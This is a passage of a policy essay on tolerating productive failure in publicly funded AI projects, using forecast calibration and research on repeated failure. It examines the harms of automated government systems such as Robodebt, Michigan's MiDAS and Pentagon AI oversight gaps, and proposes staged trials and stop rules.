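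The other likely explanation is that the projects were not independent. If all 50 relied on one assumption that had a 50 percent chance of being false, the chance that none would succeed would also be about 50 percent. Managers should therefore record what their projects have in common as well as how likely each is to succeed.

Too many successes would also be suspicious. If the 10 percent estimates were right, the chance of 15 or more successes would be less than 1 in 10,000. Such a result would probably mean that the managers had chosen easier projects than they claimed.

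Counting successes does not show whether managers can tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose one manager gives all 50 projects a 10 percent chance of success, while another gives ten of them 40 percent and the other 40 2.5 percent each. Both expect five successes. If four of those ten and one of the others succeed, the second manager's forecasts were much more useful. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first manager scores 0.090 while the second scores 0.068.

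Managers have to write down their forecasts before the work begins, because they may later misremember them to fit the outcome. A manager whose project failed, for example, may sincerely remember having thought it a long shot. The forecast also needs a date and a definition of success, or a manager could call a failure a success by choosing an easier target. McGrath similarly recommends declaring a project's assumptions and choosing the checkpoints in advance.

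A manager who wants a project approved has a reason to exaggerate its chances. To reduce this, the agency could collect forecasts just after it decides what to fund, including some from people with no stake in the project. The Good Science Project's director writes that funders don't ask reviewers and program managers for the probability of failure, although they easily could. IARPA would be a good place to start, since it once ran what it calls the world's largest forecasting experiment, on geopolitical events.

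The check works poorly for a single program. If ten projects each have a 10 percent chance of success, a manager whose forecasts are perfect still has a 35 percent chance of no successes. An agency would need to combine results from several programs or years. It should also record how valuable each success was, because one very large success may matter more than five small ones.

Forecasts are also more useful than a target success rate. Russell reports an unofficial consensus that 5 to 30 percent of such an agency's programs should succeed. An agency can meet that target by funding bad projects, but if its managers had honestly forecast a 30 percent success rate, those projects would succeed less often than forecast.

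### What a second attempt can show

Funders often have to decide whether a team that failed should get another chance. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied people and groups that failed repeatedly, using data on 776,721 NIH grant applications, the careers of 253,579 people involved in start-ups, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. In the start-up data, success meant selling shares to the public or selling the company at a high price within five years of the first venture capital investment.

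Those who eventually succeeded had failed about as often as those who gave up, so persistence alone did not separate them. Their first attempts were also about equally good. Only the eventual winners had improved by the second attempt, and only they took less and less time between attempts.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from the last few attempts or makes a new one, which may be better or worse. The better the old version, the more likely the person is to reuse it. In the main example, someone who considers only the last attempt soon stops improving, while someone who considers the last two keeps improving. Considering the last three gives the same long-run rate of improvement as considering every past attempt.

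The model supports keeping good records of recent failures, but the evidence behind it has weaknesses. For grant applicants, the improvement and the gap at the second attempt were only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. For start-ups, the researchers judged quality by how much venture capital a company raised, and that money may itself have helped the company succeed. They also grouped people by their eventual outcome. People who get worse scores are more likely to give up, so low scores may have partly caused the quitting. None of the data concerns teams working on publicly funded AI.

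A funder can still use the idea cautiously. A vehicle-finding team whose score rose from 60 percent on its first attempt to 72 percent on its second has a stronger case for funding a third than one whose score rose from 60 to 61. The team should also be able to explain which parts it kept and which it replaced. But the study found a difference between group averages, so a funder should not reject a team solely because its second attempt was disappointing.

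### What AI failure rates measure

Critics of AI spending often quote very high failure rates, but those figures can't distinguish productive failures from waste, and some do not measure failed projects at all. People often credit the 2024 RAND report with the claim that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology, but RAND did not measure that rate. Its newsletter introduces the number with "by some estimates". The report's 65 interviews help explain why projects fail, but they can't show how often.

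MyBusinessFuture gives a more precise number, 80.3 percent, but it is no more reliable. The site describes it as the result of RAND's meta-analysis of 65 AI initiatives, a description that apparently confuses the 65 people RAND interviewed with 65 projects.

An even more widely quoted figure, 95 percent, comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), NANDA interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 AI projects, and found that 95 percent of pilots had produced no discernible savings or increase in profits. A later Fortune article (2025) applied the number to all company AI initiatives.

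Robert Wiblin argues that even the report's claim about pilots is wrong. Out of every 100 companies surveyed, about 80 had never piloted a custom AI tool, 15 had tried one without success, and five reported success within six months, by a very demanding standard. The 95 percent "failure rate" includes the 80 that never tried. Among companies that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. Wiblin also points out that over 90 percent of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT for their work.

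Other surveys measure different outcomes. Fortune cites a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. More recently, Gartner, which sells advice on avoiding such failures, reported in *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* that companies had abandoned at least half of their generative AI projects after a proof of concept, apparently by the end of 2025.

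Gartner's figure is newer but no better for judging waste. A company that runs cheap trials and drops the bad ideas will abandon most of its projects. The fairly good trial in the earlier example would stop 86 percent of them, and the funder would gain by it. A high abandonment rate is alarming only if the projects had already cost a lot or the company learned nothing from them.

These surveys also cover companies, most of which were trying to use existing AI, whereas public research agencies often fund AI that does not exist yet. Calculating a useful rate for public projects would mean taking every project an agency began in a given year, following each for several years, and judging it by the definition of success written down at the start. GAO could not even calculate what share of DARPA's successfully completed programs produced technology that reached users, because DARPA's records were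 too inconsistent.

### Calling every failure a lesson

If an agency accepts productive failures, its managers will learn to describe every failure as productive. Some people around these agencies already come close to doing this. Macedonia told the Learning Agency that all DARPA programs achieve some results, so from a scientific standpoint almost none are failures. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist, said that "countless" DARPA-funded AI projects had advanced the field without solving the problem. That may be true, but hardly any project could fail by that standard.

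The Learning Agency's best example is Have Blue, a program that built two aircraft to test stealth technology. Both were lost, but the Air Force went on to adopt stealth. Anyone can confirm that adoption, but for many AI projects it is very hard to tell whether they advanced their field.

Even with Edmondson's criteria, it can still be hard to tell a productive failure from waste. In Roland Berger's *Amy Edmondson on how to fail intelligently*, she acknowledges that people can assess all of them subjectively. Almost any project has a goal, and a manager can write a plausible hypothesis after seeing the result.

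The answers to the five questions are somewhat harder to manipulate if they depend on evidence the manager does not control. Someone else can store the forecasts, outsiders can run the tests, and auditors can check payment dates for a random sample of finished projects. Managers should also have to make their lessons specific enough to be disproved. "Software trained on these generated pictures does not find vehicles under real nets" is a useful lesson because another team could test it, whereas "engaging stakeholders is valuable" is too vague to disprove.

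An agency will still have to use some judgment, especially about whether a project was worth trying. The checks also take time, so the agency should keep them brief for small awards. A $50,000 trial may need only a forecast, a test score and a page of explanation.

Stricter checks could also make people hide failures. When Edmondson asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserved blame, they usually said 2 to 5 percent. But they said 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. These are guesses, but they suggest why staff keep quiet. At Ford in 2006, managers rated all their operations green in the new chief executive's first meetings, although the company had lost several billion dollars the year before. After one manager reported a serious defect and the chief executive applauded, others began to admit problems. An agency should penalize a missing record or a late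 warning more than a failed experiment.

Agency leaders have their own reason to avoid keeping records. As Russell writes, "an agency can't be attacked for what it isn't set up to know". Another reply to Russell's essay, from a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, describes federal funders who became more cautious after the political backlash over Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving a federal loan. Tesla succeeded after borrowing from the same program, but Solyndra's failure attracted more attention. An agency could more easily defend 45 failures out of 50 projects if it had published that forecast in advance than if it first mentioned the odds at a congressional hearing.

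## When a failing AI system harms the public

An agency can defend 45 failures out of 50 if each failure costs only the money spent on it. That defense no longer works once AI systems help decide who receives benefits, whom the police arrest or where a missile lands, because a success elsewhere in the portfolio does not compensate the people harmed.

Suppose an agency uses ten AI systems in benefits offices. Nine save $10 million each, while the tenth wrongly demands $2,000 from each of 10,000 people. The portfolio has a net gain of $70 million, but those 10,000 people lose $20 million, and the savings from the other nine systems don't compensate them. If nobody notices the mistake, the agency will record the $20 million as another saving.

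These losses also have no natural limit, because the harm grows with the number of people a system affects. A $3 million system in daily use can do far more than $3 million of damage. Some of that harm can't be undone, even with compensation. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after face recognition software wrongly matched his license photograph to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours, and the city later paid him $300,000.

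### Averaged incomes in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt program tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their earnings. According to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), software compared the income people had reported with their tax records. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software used simple arithmetic, not AI, to spread the income evenly over the period worked, often a whole year.

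Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The student's income for the year was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software would calculate a debt as if the student had hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. That debt would be false, because the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

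Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when they could not resolve a discrepancy. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left people to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes in relation to jobs they had held five years earlier. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people.

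Officials had many chances to stop.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| 2015 | Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact | The department expanded the program without properly evaluating the pilots |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports described false debts and a suicide | The department paused the system, then resumed after an ombudsman accepted it as lawful |
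| From 2017 | Tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice completed or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The government's top legal adviser reached a similar conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

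The ombudsman had incomplete information. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017, and that another had misled colleagues in a second department while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It had expected to save A$4.7 billion, but according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the program saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run. In June 2026, a court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The payments are due by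 the end of 2026, seven years after the program ended. In the meantime, people went without food or fell deep into debt, and some killed themselves.

Robodebt was a budget measure with promised savings, not a research project that a tolerant funder allowed to fail, and officials concealed its flaws. It is therefore a poor argument against tolerating honest failure. A department that welcomed early bad news might have stopped it years sooner.

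### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt did with yearly income. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

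The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015, when the agency stopped letting the software decide alone.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That amounts to about 44,000 false findings of fraud in less than two years. Human involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases. Either way, requiring a person to take part is not enough. The state finished its review in 2017, but a court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until 2024.

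Both agencies had a financial reason to be slow to investigate. When a benefits system bills people for debts they do not owe, the agency receives money, so the failure can look like success until somebody outside forces a review. By contrast, a funder whose vehicle finder fails in the laboratory has lost money and wants to know why.

### Missing safeguards at the Pentagon

The US military now uses AI in decisions where a mistake can kill someone. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of this year's campaign against Iran. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, though several teams could have reviewed targets at the same time. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for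 AI* notes that a Pentagon directive requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's Responsible AI program is supposed to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the program had trouble with coordination and staffing. Its main working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with.

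The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), 29 of the program's 64 planned lines of work were still incomplete in April. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and officials believed the true number was higher.

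GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, but three did not know. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four had not identified the system's operational risks. Ten systems are too few to represent the department, and the survey took place in mid-2025, before the current AI strategy. GAO's findings are good evidence that safeguards are incomplete, but they don't show that any of these systems has harmed anyone. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem.

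Independent testing is also limited. In February 2026, the Pentagon's operational testing office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programs on the faster route for buying weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the rules the Pentagon has waived to speed up AI were overdue for removal, but they object that waiving a rule does not supply engineers, data or tests. The latest public figures they found for Maven are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but outsiders have no newer figures to check.

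Under one proposal, the Pentagon could much more quickly check whether software might endanger the network it runs on, by granting provisional approval and monitoring the software continuously. The proposal would not relax the separate check on whether the software does its job. A model that has never been compared with human analysts would stay out of targeting, however quickly it passed the security check.

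This is a sensible division, because a secure program can still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher. But some of Kane and Chaudhry's evidence points to the limits of testing. They describe how American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. The Patriot had been tested for decades, but its crews had learned to trust it and had no good way to question it when its assumptions failed. Tests therefore have to include the people who will use the system.

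### When waiting also costs lives

Defenders of speed reply that delay harms people too. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) says that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and that AI could shorten the wait by doing a first review of the documents. Many of these people were seriously ill and would have died anyway, but with a faster decision they might have had money for rent and care in their last months. A military that waits too long for a useful system may also lose soldiers the system could have protected.

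This argument is serious, but whether it holds depends on the numbers. Suppose a new tool would save ten lives a month if it works, but would kill 200 people before anyone noticed if it has a hidden flaw. A three-month trial would reliably find the flaw. The delay would lead to 30 deaths if the tool works and prevent 200 if it doesn't, so the trial saves lives on average if the chance of a flaw is above 13 percent. Below that, the agency would do better to skip the trial or find a shorter one. Officials who call for speed or caution should be able to give a rough estimate of that chance.

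An agency can sometimes avoid the choice by deciding who bears the errors. AI could immediately approve the clearest disability claims and send all others to a person, but it could not reject any itself. A wrong approval would cost the government money, and the portfolio argument would apply again. The agency would have to accept that loss, because demanding the money back from people who had applied honestly would make them pay for its mistake.

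Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing can speed up military adoption of AI, since soldiers tend to bypass systems they don't trust. GAO gives a similar reason for the Responsible AI program. This is probably true of some systems. But Kane and Chaudhry also warn that people trust fluent AI too readily, and a soldier who already trusts a system doesn't need test results to start using it. In that case testing does delay adoption, and the errors it prevents have to justify the delay.

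### Keeping an experiment contained

The safest trial uses past cases. Australia's department could have run its averaging method on a few thousand files that staff had already checked by hand, then counted how often it produced a debt that the staff had ruled out, without sending anyone a letter. Because staff had picked the most suspicious files, the result would probably have made the method look more accurate than it was. The department would therefore also have needed a random sample of ordinary files.

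The system can then run alongside human decisions without affecting them. Staff decide current claims without seeing the AI's answers, and independent reviewers later examine the cases where the AI and staff disagree. Such a trial must be large to detect rare errors. If reviewers find no serious mistakes in 3,000 cases, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Across the 866,857 reviews that Robodebt's planners first intended, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean serious mistakes for more than 800 people.

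Staff may behave differently once they can see the AI's answers. An agency could test this by giving them 100 old claims, ten of which carry a false fraud warning, and counting how many of the false warnings they catch. Staff should have no more time per claim than in normal work.

A small live pilot comes next, if the agency can reverse its effects. The agency might limit the pilot to 200 people, keep paying their benefits during any dispute, and set aside money for compensation. Restoring a payment a month after cutting it off does not undo the harm to someone who has lost an apartment. No live pilot of lethal force is reversible, so the military has to rely on test ranges, exercises and trials in which the system's output has no effect.

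People in a live pilot also need a way to appeal. The agency should explain its calculation in plain language, and someone with authority to overturn the decision should hear the appeal. If several people win appeals for the same reason, the agency should pause all similar cases. Australia's department failed to do this after its tribunal defeats. A low number of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy, because most people in the Australian pilots never made contact. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

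One named person should be able to stop the system the same day without asking permission. That person should not be responsible for delivering the system's promised savings. Authority alone may not be enough, since many Australian officials could have stopped Robodebt or pressed others to. So the agency should also publish a threshold in advance, such as two wrong decisions in a sample of 100, at which the person must stop the system and explain what happened.

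### Where research ends

A project, whatever it is called, should move from research rules to operational rules as soon as its output can change what happens to someone who has not agreed to take part. Robodebt's 2015 pilots could raise debts against real people, so they were already operations. The table applies this rule to the vehicle finder.

| How people use the software | Rules |
|---|---|
| It labels old photographs whose contents analysts already know | Research |
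| It labels new photographs, but nobody making a decision sees the labels | Research |
| Analysts use its labels to choose which photographs to examine | Operational |
| Officers use its labels to help choose targets | Operational, with the strictest tests |

The third use can cause harm even though the analysts still make every judgment. If the software fails to flag a photograph, perhaps nobody will look at it, and soldiers may drive past a launcher that an analyst would have found. An agency can keep an early pilot of this kind simple by having a second group of analysts examine all the photographs as usual.

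Research rules allow the team to miss its accuracy goal as long as it reports the result honestly. When operational rules apply, the agency should require a minimum accuracy, an independent comparison with human performance, continuous monitoring, and a clear legal basis for each decision. The required accuracy should depend on how much harm an error could do. A system that sorts photographs for later review can be allowed many more mistakes than one that helps to choose targets.

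A supplier may replace the model inside an AI system, which can put a new version into public use without anyone starting a new project. Before relying on each new version, the agency should again test it on past cases and run it briefly alongside human decisions. If the agency automates most of these tests, they may take only days, which would be compatible with the Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release. A version that fails should go back to the research team, while the agency keeps using the old one or returns the work to people.
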